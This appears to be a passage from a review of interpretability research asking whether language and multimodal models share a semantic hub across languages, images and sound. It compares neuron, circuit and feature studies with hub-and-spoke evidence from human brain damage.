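Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, compared kinds of image rather than modalities. They applied LAPE to everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving scenes and remote-sensing images in LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP. In the language model, the number of selective neurons rises over the first layers, falls sharply in the middle and rises again near the output, much as it does for language-selective neurons in Llama-2.

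Removing these neurons from the whole model had little effect. The largest loss was on questions about remote-sensing images, where LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy fell from 42.5% to 38.5%. Its score for driving scenes rose from 20.6 to 24.2, and InstructBLIP's accuracy on medical images rose from 28.1% to 30.9%.

Huo and colleagues conclude that the models don't fully use domain-specific information. As evidence, they report that removing the selective neurons changed LLaVA-NeXT's final hidden states by 17% to 50%. But nearly all of that change came from neurons in the image encoder. Removing only the language model's selective neurons changed the final states by at most 0.1%.

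This resembles what Armstrong and colleagues found for school subjects in English, which also lacked strongly dedicated neurons. Each image came with a question, so some neurons may also have responded to the question's wording. Similarly, Huo and colleagues suspect that the instructions for driving scenes, rather than the pictures, are hard for the language model.

### The same fact from a picture or a name

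*Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) challenges the hub more directly. Fu, Wang and colleagues asked models for a fact about a person or thing in three ways: with the name in text alone, with an image and a question about "the person in the image", and with both the image and the name. For each version, they ranked neurons by how much each one raised the answer's score at the last token.

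In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for the text question and the top 1,000 for the image question overlapped by only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps knowledge in separate pathways instead of a unified representation. They also found that after they edited a fact using an image and text together, the model often still gave the old answer to a text-only question.

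The third version of the question suggests another explanation for what look like separate stores. When the prompt contains both the image and the name, the top neurons overlap by about 0.93 with those for the image question and hardly at all with those for the text question. The presence of an image seems to matter much more than how the model identifies the person. An image may change which neurons are active at the last token, regardless of which fact is asked about. Adding an irrelevant picture to the text question would test this.

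The failed edits are also ambiguous. An editing method adjusts weights until the model gives the new answer to the prompts used for the edit. The resulting change may work only when an image is present, even if the model originally stored only one copy of the fact.

### Concept neurons shared by audio and text

Wu and colleagues found only a small gain in similarity between sounds and their matching labels. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing whole vectors hides the connection, because most of their dimensions are unrelated to the label. They looked for it in individual neurons of Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

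The researchers used recordings labelled by animal, emotion, speaker's gender or spoken language. For a label such as "angry", they averaged each neuron's activation over angry voices and subtracted its average for the other emotions. They did the same with short written descriptions, such as "The speaker feels angry." They then took the 100 or 200 neurons with the largest differences in each medium and kept those in both sets.

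The Jaccard similarity between the top neurons for sound and those for text averages 0.09 to 0.26, depending on the model and type of label, compared with about 0.0002 or less for random sets. Roughly 17% to 42% of the top neurons for sound are therefore also top neurons for text. Matching labels overlap more than mismatched ones. In Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, the average similarity for animals is 0.245 when the labels match and 0.093 when they don't. A concept's top neurons are thus partly shared between media, but most of them differ, as they do between languages in BLOOM.

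To test whether the models use the shared neurons, Lin and colleagues switched off growing numbers of them and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the recordings. The table shows how many neurons they had to switch off before accuracy fell by more than a tenth of its original value and stayed down. "Own" is the task whose neurons they switched off, and "others" is the average for the three other tasks.

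| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni, own | Qwen2.5-Omni, others | Audio Flamingo 3, own | Audio Flamingo 3, others | DeSTA2.5-Audio, own | DeSTA2.5-Audio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1,745 | 36,014 | 984 | 123,275 | 5,973 | 5,973 |
| Emotion | 1,618 | 71,812 | 5,862 | 180,203 | 10,336 | 26,763 |
| Gender | 1,255 | 264,115 | 74,073 | 251,664 | 317 | 93,948 |
| Language | 3,817 | 107,461 | 19,538 | 102,782 | 5,430 | 5,430 |

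In ten of the twelve cases, performance on the task itself drops first. The gender result for Audio Flamingo 3 is unreliable because it held in only 39% of repeated samples of the test data. The other results were mostly reliable.

The prompt lists the labels as written answer options, so switching off "angry" neurons could stop a model from reading the option "angry" rather than from hearing anger. Lin and colleagues checked this in Qwen2.5-Omni's emotion task by switching the neurons off only at the audio tokens. The damage was still selective, but producing it required switching off 12,804 neurons instead of 1,618. Much of the original effect therefore came from other parts of the prompt.

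In the steering test, the researchers computed the difference between two labels from text alone and added it to the shared neurons while the model processed a recording. For 42 of 72 labels, this produced the target answer more often than steering random neurons did. When steered toward "happy", Qwen2.5-Omni chose that label for every silent clip, compared with 20% of clips without steering and 45% with the most effective random set of neurons. The model had to answer with the letter of an option, so the steering did more than make the word "happy" more likely. Steering only the audio tokens also worked, but less strongly.

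The effect was much weaker in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where 7 of 24 labels passed the test, compared with 18 in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17 in Audio Flamingo 3. DeSTA2.5-Audio's developers kept its language model fixed, while the other two models' developers trained theirs further on audio and text. DeSTA2.5-Audio also receives a written transcript of any speech, from which it can often identify the spoken language without using the audio neurons.

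### Removing most of the variation in the audio

Shared neurons show that some information from sound enters the same processing as text, but not what happens to the rest. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) examined the adapter's output, where sound or images enter the language model. Billa uses "modality collapse" to mean a model's failure to use information present in its input, such as the emotion in a voice.

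Billa found the directions in which the adapter's output varies most and compared each with ordinary text:

alignment = variance of text along the direction / variance of the audio or image vectors along it

A direction counts as modality-specific if this ratio is below 0.5, and as text-aligned otherwise. Billa removed sets of directions by deleting each vector's component along them, and measured the change in the language model's loss on 200 examples per model. The table shows these changes, with the share of the adapter's variance removed in brackets. A negative change means better predictions.

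| Model | Modality-specific directions removed | Text-aligned directions removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | −0.1% (97.6%) | +1.0% (1.8%) | +0.2% (0.1%) |
| Ultravox | −1.4% (63.6%) | −0.3% (29.4%) | +0.3% (2.8%) |
| Prismatic-D | −11.1% (71.0%) | −0.07% (29.0%) | −5.1% (39.1%) |
| Prismatic-S | −0.5% (24.6%) | −0.7% (36.2%) | −0.2% (10.6%) |

In Qwen2-Audio, five modality-specific directions account for almost all the variance, yet removing them slightly improves the model's text predictions. Removing five text-aligned directions, which account for only 1.8% of the variance, makes its predictions worse. Ultravox, the other speech model, also improves when its modality-specific directions are removed.

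The two Prismatic models take images and differ only in their encoder. Prismatic-S's encoder was trained to match images with text, while Prismatic-D's was trained on images alone. Of the 100 largest directions, 53 are modality-specific in Prismatic-D and 14 in Prismatic-S, so a text-trained encoder evidently does some of the conversion before the language model receives its output. Removing random directions also helps Prismatic-D, which is unsurprising because about half of them would be modality-specific too.

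The labels can be misleading because the ratio has the audio's own variance in its denominator. Suppose text has a variance of 1 in every direction. A direction in which the audio has a variance of 100 gets a ratio of 0.01 and counts as modality-specific, while one in which the audio has a variance of 0.5 gets a ratio of 2 and counts as text-aligned. Directions in which the audio has very large variance will therefore tend to be labelled modality-specific, whatever they represent. Variance also doesn't measure how much useful information a direction holds.

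Billa calls the text-aligned information in Qwen2-Audio essential, but removing those five directions raises the loss by only 1.0%. The experiment has no condition with all the audio removed. If removing all of it also raised the loss only slightly, the model would be predicting most of the text from the words already in its context, and the test would be weak evidence about how it uses sound.

### A hub or a text decoder

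A hub could produce Billa's result. The input spoke would extract the sound's meaning in a form close to text, and the model could do without most of the remaining information, such as the room's acoustics. But a language model that ignores whatever doesn't resemble text would also produce this result.

The two explanations differ over meaning that writing seldom conveys, such as anger in the tone of a voice. A hub for meaning in general should make this available. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states of Ultravox's last layer identified which of six emotions a speaker expressed 55.7% of the time. When Billa asked Ultravox itself, it was right only 17.3% of the time, which is about chance. The information reached the last layer without affecting the answer.

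Billa then trained Ultravox to name the emotion by adjusting a small number of added weights. Its accuracy rose to 61.8%, while the classifier's rose less, to 63.2%. The added weights were all in the attention layers, so the feed-forward neurons stayed the same. Most of the information was already in the model, which had to learn to use it.

Ultravox therefore looks more like a text decoder that also carries information it doesn't use than a hub that accepts every kind of meaning. Qwen2.5-Omni is a better candidate for a hub because the neurons that help it recognise emotions also respond to written descriptions of them. The two results are compatible if a model connects sound to its existing concepts mainly where training rewards this. DeSTA2.5-Audio's weaker results fit this explanation, but its transcripts and different language model could also account for them.

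### Gaps in the evidence on images and sound

None of these studies removes the neurons for text, images and sound separately and measures the damage to each, as the language studies do for languages. MINER's main experiment removes the neurons for all modalities together, and MMNeuron compares images with other images. Lin and colleagues come closest, but all four of their tasks use recordings. They could extend the test by removing the "angry" neurons and measuring how well the model recognises anger in written dialogue. If the neurons belong to a shared mechanism, performance should fall there too.

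The range of models and materials is also narrower. Billa tested five models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues used 500 recordings per task and five written descriptions per label. Nearly all the evidence comes from encoders attached to language models that had already learned from text. In such a model, a shared space close to text may result from the order of training. A model that learned from text, images and sound together from the start, and could produce all three, would be a fairer test of whether a hub develops when text isn't learned first. It would also have output spokes for images and sound, so an experimenter could fill in the two missing columns of the damage matrix.

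## Comparisons of whole circuits across languages and modalities

A task usually depends on many neurons and attention heads working together, so some researchers compare circuits instead of single neurons. A circuit is a small set of components that is enough for a model to do one task. If a model uses a shared mechanism for images and text, or for English and Chinese, its circuits for the same task should contain mostly the same components.

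### How to find and test a circuit

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*Same Task, Different Circuits*, 2025) looked for circuits in three models that accept both images and text. They treated each neuron and attention head (a unit that carries information between tokens) as a separate component at each position in the prompt.

Their method starts with two prompts that have the same form but different answers. For example, both might ask how many bananas there are, with one listing two bananas among other objects and the other listing three. The logit difference, which is the score the model gives "2" minus the score it gives "3", measures its preference for the right answer. A component matters if replacing its activation with the one from the other prompt changes this difference.

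Trying this with each component in turn would take too long, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effect of all of them together:

effect ≈ |(activation on the other prompt − activation on this prompt) × gradient|

The gradient is the rate at which the logit difference changes with the activation, averaged over five inputs spaced between the two prompts. The components with the largest average effects form the circuit.

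To test whether a circuit is enough for the task, they left it intact and gave every other component its activation from the other prompt. They then calculated

faithfulness = (D_circuit − D_none) / (D_full − D_none)

where D_full is the logit difference in the whole model, D_circuit is the difference with only the circuit intact, and D_none is the difference with every component replaced. Suppose the whole model prefers "2" by 4 points. With every component replaced, it prefers "3" by 4 points, so D_none is −4. If the circuit alone prefers "2" by 2.4 points, its faithfulness is (2.4 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.8. For each task, Nikankin and colleagues kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8 on prompts they had not used to find it.

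High faithfulness shows that a circuit is nearly sufficient, but not that it is necessary, because a model with backup components may have several highly faithful circuits.

### The same task with an image or a text

Nikankin and colleagues wrote five tasks that a model can do from either an image or a text. The tasks are counting objects, solving an arithmetic problem, naming the colour of an object from its position in a row, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model is with the text than with the image. A negative number means the model does better with the image.

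| Task | Qwen2-VL 7B | Pixtral 12B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.4 | −16.8 | 15.9 |
| Arithmetic | 31.6 | 3.0 | 11.5 |
| Colour by position | 12.6 | −3.2 | 30.1 |
| Factual recall | 5.4 | 38.4 | 14.2 |
| Sentiment | 4.8 | 28.6 | 6.1 |

The models do better with text in 13 of the 15 comparisons. To find out why, the researchers divided each circuit into three parts: the components at the positions of the data (the image or the text that describes it), at the positions of the question, and at the last position, where the model produces its answer. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, corrected so that random circuits score 0 and a perfect match scores 1.

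The circuits for images and text overlap by only 18% on average. The overlap is close to zero for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the answer. For two sets of the same size, an overlap of 38% means that each shares a little over half of its components with the other, and 12% means about a fifth.

The near-zero overlap for the data is unsurprising, since image patches and words are very different inputs. The 12% overlap for the question is more surprising, because its wording is practically the same in both versions. Gemma 3's circuits also overlap little, even though its language model was trained on both images and text from the start, so the separation doesn't come only from attaching an image encoder to a finished language model.

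However, the scores probably make the circuits look more separate than they are. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the circuit for images contains a larger share of the model's components than the circuit for text. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL, the shares are 8% for images and 2% for text. If one set is four times the size of another, their Jaccard similarity can't exceed 25%, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one. How much the difference in size lowers the scores for the question and the answer depends on how each circuit's components are spread over the prompt.

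Some of the difference between two circuits comes from the search used to find them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) reports that in image-recognition transformers, circuits for the same class of object share a core of connections but differ between runs of the search. A fairer standard for overlap across languages or modalities would therefore be the overlap between two circuits found for the same text task with different prompts, rather than a perfect match.

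Comparing unrelated tasks would also help interpret the 12% overlap that Nikankin and colleagues report. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that when circuits consist of large components, any two tasks in the Gemma 2 models can have a Jaccard similarity between 0.62 and 1. When circuits consist of single neurons, the average similarity between tasks never exceeds 0.12. By that standard, 12% is not clearly more than two unrelated tasks would share, though Nikankin and colleagues used other models and averaged the scores for neurons and attention heads.

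Recordings of activity give a very different impression. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, a text-only mathematics model and a vision-language model from the Qwen2.5 family share 4,703 of the 6,312 neurons that are active in either model on reasoning tasks. But two models can activate the same neurons without depending on them equally, and the paper compares related models rather than two versions of a task in one model.

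### Swapping parts of the circuits

Low overlap shows that the circuits have different components, but those components might perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by swapping parts between circuits. For example, they took the circuit for counting words, replaced its question part with the one from the circuit for counting objects in images, and measured how faithful the result was on text prompts. They made the opposite swap on image prompts and averaged the two scores. For comparison, they replaced each part with the same number of random components.

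Swapping the question or answer parts has little effect on faithfulness, but in every task, swapping the data parts lowers it to the level of random components.

*Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) found the same pattern for sound and text. In a Qwen model, the data parts have an overlap of about 0.01, and swapping them reduces performance almost to chance. The question and answer parts are interchangeable. The question parts overlap much more than they did for images, with scores of 0.54 to 0.68 in the two models tested. Low overlap between question parts is therefore not a general feature of multimodal models.

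The exchange changes which components stay intact, but not the input they process. When the question part of the image circuit replaces the one in the text circuit, its components process text well enough to keep the circuit faithful, so calling them "image components" would be misleading. The model may have a larger pool of components that can process the question, and rely most on a different selection from it for each modality. Alternatively, the few components that both selections share may account for most of the performance. Exchanging only the components that differ would distinguish these possibilities.

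### Different components and a shared space

These results count against a strictly shared mechanism, because the components that matter most for an image are mostly not the ones that matter most for the matching text. They don't count against a shared space in the same way, because different components can produce the same representation, as with the separate neurons for "dog" and "perro".

The swap test gives some evidence that this happens. A replacement question part can work only if its components can use the data part's output and the answer part can use the output of those components. If images and text occupied disjoint subspaces throughout the model, a part selected for one should fail on the other.

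The part of the circuit that processes the question can't work on the question alone. To count bananas, the model has to combine the word "banana" with information from the picture, and components selected on text prompts can evidently do this when the information comes from image patches. This weakens the objection that the components are bound to be interchangeable because the question and the answer are text in both versions, and that the model has a single text mechanism with a separate image processor in front of it. The objection is still somewhat plausible, especially for the answer part.

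Swapping the data parts between modalities failed, but this is also compatible with a hub. These components convert raw image vectors or words into a form the rest of the model can use, as an input spoke does, and there is no reason to expect one spoke to work in place of another. The result would be much more damaging to the hypothesis if swapping the question and answer parts had also failed, because each modality would then need its own components from beginning to end, as it would with separate stores.

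Two circuits can do the same job without sharing a semantic space. Similarly, two calculators can add numbers by the same method but store them in different formats, so that no part of one would work in the other. The evidence for a shared space comes from exchanging parts within one model, not from a similarity between two algorithms.

### Images that reach a text-like form too late

Since only the data parts of the circuits fail the swap test, Nikankin and colleagues looked there for the cause of the models' lower accuracy on images. For each image token, they found the most similar hidden state among the tokens of the matching text at the same layer. The average similarity rises gradually and becomes high only in later layers, after the question tokens have already taken information from the image. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that the image representations become text-like too late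 for the models to make full use of them.

They tested this idea by back-patching. They ran the model on an image once and saved the hidden states of the image tokens from a later layer. They then ran it again on the same prompt and replaced the image tokens' states at an earlier layer with the saved ones. For counting in Qwen2-VL, the best results came from moving states from around layer 20 to around layer 15. Back-patching gives the question tokens access to more fully processed image representations without further training.

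Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, and without that result the average would be about 3.7. Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. On 3,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard test, accuracy rose by 3.2 points in Qwen2-VL, 4.0 in Pixtral and 4.6 in Gemma 3. Nikankin and colleagues report results for the best pair of layers they found for each model and task, so some of the improvement may come from selecting the best of many attempts.

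Back-patching also gives the model more computation, because the image tokens pass through some layers twice. The control applied back-patching to text prompts, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of cases. This control is weaker than it seems because Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3 already answer 99% of the arithmetic problems and over 97% of the sentiment questions correctly from text, which leaves almost no room to improve. But more processing does not always help with images, since repeating the procedure usually lowered accuracy. In factual recall, the control beat back-patching in more than half of the cases for two of the three models, so a late conversion doesn't explain that gap well.

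Another limitation is that the similarity measure compares each image only with its own text, whereas Wu and colleagues also compared images with unrelated captions. Without that comparison, a rising score could partly mean that image tokens become more like text in general, rather than more like the text with the same meaning.

Even so, back-patching suggests that representations at different depths are at least partly compatible, since an early layer can use a hidden state from a much later one. If image tokens are still becoming more similar to text in the later layers, a search for a hub at one fixed middle layer will underestimate how much images and text eventually share. This may be one reason Wu and colleagues found only a small similarity gain for images.

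### Text that changes the representation of an image

Nikankin and colleagues put the data before the question, so the question cannot affect how these models represent the picture. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, reversed the order, giving Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B an instruction and then an image, usually of two or three coloured shapes.

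They trained a simple classifier to tell, from the hidden states at an object's position, whether the instruction had asked about that object. In Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy is near chance in the early layers and peaks in the middle to late ones. Accuracy stays at chance in every layer if the text before the image only describes the objects, so the signal marks an object as relevant to the task, not just mentioned in the text.

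To find out whether the model uses the signal, Song and colleagues took the average difference between an object's hidden states when it was relevant and when it was not. Adding this vector to the hidden states of a blue cross could make the model include the cross in a count of green shapes. This kind of intervention changed the answer in about 60% of counting problems and nearly all yes-or-no and spatial ones. A vector from one task usually worked in the others, and vectors from the simple drawings also worked on photographs.

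Instructions also affect how strongly the model represents an object's properties. "Focus on the shape" strengthens the part of the hidden state that corresponds to the object's shape, and an instruction about colour does the same for colour. When the researchers froze the relevant object's hidden states from a given layer onwards, the model became less confident in the right answer. But freezing stops all further processing of the object, so this doesn't prove that the drop in confidence came from the missing emphasis on shape or colour.

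Text that comes before an image can change how the model processes the image tokens, which would be hard to explain if the model processed each kind of data separately in its own subspace. The experiment does not show that the word "red" and a red patch have the same representation, because Song and colleagues derived their vectors for shapes and colours from images alone. Separate representations could still influence each other through attention.

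### The same grammar in different languages

Circuits for two languages overlap more than circuits for images and text, at least in tasks that involve the same grammatical operation. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". One group of attention heads detects the repeated name, another suppresses attention to it, and a third copies the remaining name.

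In BLOOM-560M, the same heads do nearly all of these jobs in English and Chinese. The researchers counted how often each head made an important contribution, and the counts for the two languages had a correlation of 0.72. The correlation between this task and an unrelated one, both in English, was 0.48. The task therefore matters more than the language for this circuit, although the 0.48 correlation shows that some heads are important in almost any task.

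Zhang and colleagues also compared GPT-2 small, trained on English, with a version of CPM that has the same architecture but was trained on Chinese. The two models use largely the same algorithm but have no components in common.

When two languages differ in grammar, part of the circuit differs too. English changes the verb in the past tense ("walk" becomes "walked"), while Chinese does not. In Qwen2-0.5B, some heads copy the verb in both languages, but the heads and feed-forward layers that supply the past-tense ending are active mainly in English. The past-tense components would count as language-selective, but they perform an operation that Chinese doesn't require, so they provide little evidence about whether the languages share a space of meaning.

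*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 29 languages and five families of models. It examines the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "I walk" and "she walks". Models use similar heads for languages that mark agreement with verb endings, and these heads distribute their attention similarly across those languages. Languages without such endings resemble this group much less. English falls in between, and is closer to that group in the third person singular, the only tested case where an English verb needs an ending. Comparing English with other languages can therefore give different results for "I walk" and "she walks". The study covers only attention heads, and uses an artificial prompt that asks for the conjugation of a verb.

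The reverse also seems to occur, with shared components but different representations. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used the task with two names in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. They traced which earlier components made each head attend to a particular token, and which direction in the hidden state carried the information, which they call a signal. The multilingual model mGPT uses many of the same components in all four languages, but the signals between them often depend on the language.

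Even so, the circuits group first by the order of the names, and only then by language. GPT-2's circuits differ between the two orders even within English, so the circuits for two languages may differ no more than those for two ways of writing one English sentence. Franco and colleagues also found that related languages have more similar circuits, but with four languages they had only six pairs to compare.

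All of these tasks concern form more than meaning, so the studies are better evidence for shared mechanisms than for a shared semantic space.

### Opposites in Claude and smaller models

Finding the opposite of a word requires knowing what the word means. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates the model's feed-forward layers using features that are easier to interpret than neurons. They drew a graph showing how the features influenced one another and the answer.

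The three graphs have the same main parts. Features for smallness and for opposites are active in several languages, and together they activate features for largeness. Separate features track the language of the prompt and help determine whether the model outputs "large", "grand" or "大".

The researchers tested each part by replacing it. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each prompt's language. When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, again from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Changing the language features changed the answer's language but not its meaning.

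Among the circuit studies, these replacements come closest to the exchange the hub hypothesis requires. Meaning taken from English works in French and Chinese, and the model still chooses the output language separately. But the synonym features needed about six times their normal activation, which suggests that the graph leaves out part of the mechanism. The transcoder also doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do, which matters for one important step in this circuit.

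The study also illustrates how circuit overlap can understate sharing. Of 27 features in the multilingual parts of the graphs, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. Comparing the graphs would count the other 10 shared features as differences.

English has a special position in that the features for largeness promote the English word more directly than its equivalents in other languages. This fits earlier evidence that the shared space of many models lies close to English. Across translations of longer texts, the features active in different languages overlap most in the middle layers, and they overlap more in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

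Because a transcoder feature is not a neuron, two languages could activate the same feature while the model used different neurons to produce the result. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reduces this uncertainty by repeating the study on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, with six words in nine languages. It finds tens of neurons that encode the concept or its attribute, and hundreds that encode the language. Language neurons are the majority in this circuit because the model needs many neurons to distinguish nine languages but only a few to represent "small", so their number is not evidence that each language represents meaning separately.

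Claude and Llama learned from a lot of English, so the shared features might exist only because English dominates. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They used entropy, as LAPE does, to score how evenly each feature was active across languages. In the 12-layer models, features are most multilingual in the middle layers, whatever the share of English. A model trained on equal amounts of the other four languages, with no English, shows the same pattern.

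This is good evidence that a shared middle doesn't need a dominant language. It may need depth, because the four-layer models do not show the pattern. Harrasse and colleagues also traced individual circuits and found that those for determiners, words like "a" and "the", remain mostly language-specific. We would expect this if languages share meanings more readily than grammatical words.

### Similar features that are not interchangeable

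If two languages activate the same features, exchanging the values of those features between them should have little effect. In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested this in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The models attempted school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the researchers kept only problems that a model had solved in all six languages.

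They trained two sparse autoencoders on each layer, one only to reconstruct the hidden states and the other also to produce similar features for the same problem in different languages. For each pair of languages, they replaced the values of features active in both with those from the other language and measured how much the model's prediction after its reasoning changed. They then subtracted the effect of exchanges within one language and divided the result by the number of features exchanged. A lower score means the features are more interchangeable.

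The table gives the share of the ordinary autoencoder's features that are active in both languages, the average gain in similarity from the second autoencoder, and the number of layers where the second autoencoder also made features more interchangeable. The similarity measure, CKA, runs from 0 to 1 and compares the arrangement of the same set of problems in two languages.

| Model | Features active in both languages | Gain in similarity | Layers with more interchangeable features |
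|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |

Similarity rose in nearly every layer, but the features became more interchangeable in 39 of the 78 layers. Llama had the largest average gain in similarity, but its features became more interchangeable in fewer than half of its layers. In Gemma, the features became less interchangeable in every layer.

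Only the autoencoder differed between the two conditions; the language models were the same. A researcher can therefore make two languages look much more alike by choosing different features, without changing how the model works. This is a good reason to be cautious about any claim of a shared space that rests on similarity alone, including claims based on sparse autoencoders.

The interchangeability score has problems too. Bogdanov and Huang count layer 17 of Qwen3-1.7B as a success, although the total disruption there grew by more than half and the model's top prediction changed slightly more often. The score improved from 0.046 to 0.029 per feature, but the number of features exchanged rose from about 19 to 47.

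The experiment also matched positions by counting tokens back from the end of each solution. A Russian solution and an English one may be at different steps 200 tokens before the end, and exchanging features between them would then disrupt the model even if both languages represented each step identically. Disruption is therefore only weak evidence against a shared space.

A high rate of feature sharing can mean little. In Gemma, about 90% of active features are the same in any two languages, yet exchanging their values between languages changed the top prediction in 18% to 63% of cases, depending on the layer. Bogdanov and Huang ran a control in one layer, where values from a different mathematics problem did slightly less damage than values from the same problem in another language. Across all the models, the features that languages shared most consistently tended to respond to the end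 of a sentence or to words that introduce an answer, rather than to the steps of the calculation.

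## Evidence from human brains

Brain damage can destroy what a person knows about an object, or it can block one way of accessing that knowledge while leaving the others intact. Neuroscientists developed the hub-and-spoke model largely to explain this difference, so their evidence shows which kinds of selective damage can occur in a system with a hub.

### Loss of a route and loss of meaning

People with word deafness have difficulty understanding spoken words, but they can recall everything they know about the same things when they read the words or see pictures (Lambon Ralph, 2014, *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown*). Their knowledge is intact, but they have lost one input route to it. In semantic dementia, the knowledge itself deteriorates, so patients do worse with words, pictures, sounds, smells and touch, and also when they speak, write, draw or use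 objects.

In the nineteenth century, Meynert and Wernicke proposed that a concept consists only of links between separate stores for each sense and for words. On that view, only widespread brain damage could impair concepts in general. Semantic dementia is evidence against this because it impairs concepts in general, yet the damage is greatest in the anterior temporal lobes, and perception and everyday memory for events largely survive. The hub-and-spoke model keeps the separate stores as spokes and adds a hub in the anterior temporal lobes that connects them.

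*The neural and computational bases of semantic cognition* (Lambon Ralph, Jefferies and colleagues, 2017) cites the consistency of the patients' errors as further support. In every modality, patients do worst with things that are unfamiliar or unusual for their category, and with questions that require specific knowledge. Simple knowledge of numbers is the main exception.

Researchers trained a small neural network to take one kind of information about a thing, such as the outline of an elephant, and fill in the rest, such as its colour and name, through a shared layer. Damaging that layer reproduced the core features of semantic dementia, including errors like those of the patients. This shows that losing such a hub could cause the disease, but other kinds of damage might cause it too.

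Magnetic stimulation can briefly disrupt a hub or a spoke in healthy people. When researchers stimulated the anterior temporal lobe, participants became slower at naming animals, objects people handle and other man-made objects, all to the same degree. Stimulating a parietal region thought to store how to handle objects slowed only the naming of objects people handle.

The second result suggests a difference between brains and language models as the semantic hub hypothesis describes them. The brain's spokes hold some of the knowledge, such as how to grip a tool, whereas a language model's spokes need only convert inputs and outputs. If a model's spokes also held knowledge, removing one could remove some content, but that loss would not show that the model has no hub.

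Hub damage doesn't have to affect every task or language equally. Lambon Ralph notes that it usually impairs performance more on tasks with words than on tasks with pictures, because a picture shows some of an object's properties, while a word has only an arbitrary link to its meaning. Bilingual people with semantic dementia often do worse in their weaker language, and some understand a word in one language but not its translation. This may be because the links between the hub and the words of the weaker language are more fragile, though some clinicians think it is a sign of separate stores of word meaning.

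Not all researchers accept that the brain has a hub. *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* describes two alternatives: a distributed system without a hub, and a system in which language helps people generalise across concepts. *Why Are the Right and Left Hemisphere Conceptual Representations Different?* questions whether a loss in every modality must mean the damaged representations were abstract.

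### Double dissociation

If a patient does badly on one task and well on another, the first task may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern. For example, damage towards the back of the underside of the brain can impair knowledge of living things more than knowledge of man-made things, while damage where the temporal and parietal lobes meet can impair knowledge of tools more than knowledge of living things. Lambon Ralph and colleagues recount that some researchers have used such cases to argue that the brain has independent systems for animals, tools and other categories.

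The hub-and-spoke model can explain the same cases with a single hub. Many animals have similar outlines, so telling them apart depends on fine visual detail, while knowledge of tools depends more on how people handle them. Damage to a visual spoke should therefore impair knowledge of animals most, and damage to the spoke for handling objects should impair knowledge of tools most.

A harder case is herpes simplex encephalitis, a brain infection that damages much the same region as semantic dementia. People who have had it often do much better with man-made things than with living ones, which is very rare in semantic dementia. But the difference disappears when they have to distinguish specific types, such as a poodle from other dogs or a bread knife from other knives, because they are then severely impaired with both. At the level of "dog" or "knife", animals are easier to confuse with one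 another than man-made things are, which may explain much of the difference.

Artificial networks show why a double dissociation is weak evidence for separate systems. *Commentary on Thomas* describes an experiment from *Double dissociation without modularity* (Plaut, 1995) in which a network learned to map written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network. Damaging these connections mainly impaired performance on concrete words, while damaging the feed-forward connections mainly impaired performance on abstract ones, even though the network had no separate system for either type of word.

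Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents a network with a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations are the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network at random, a few will do unusually badly on one task and a few on the other.

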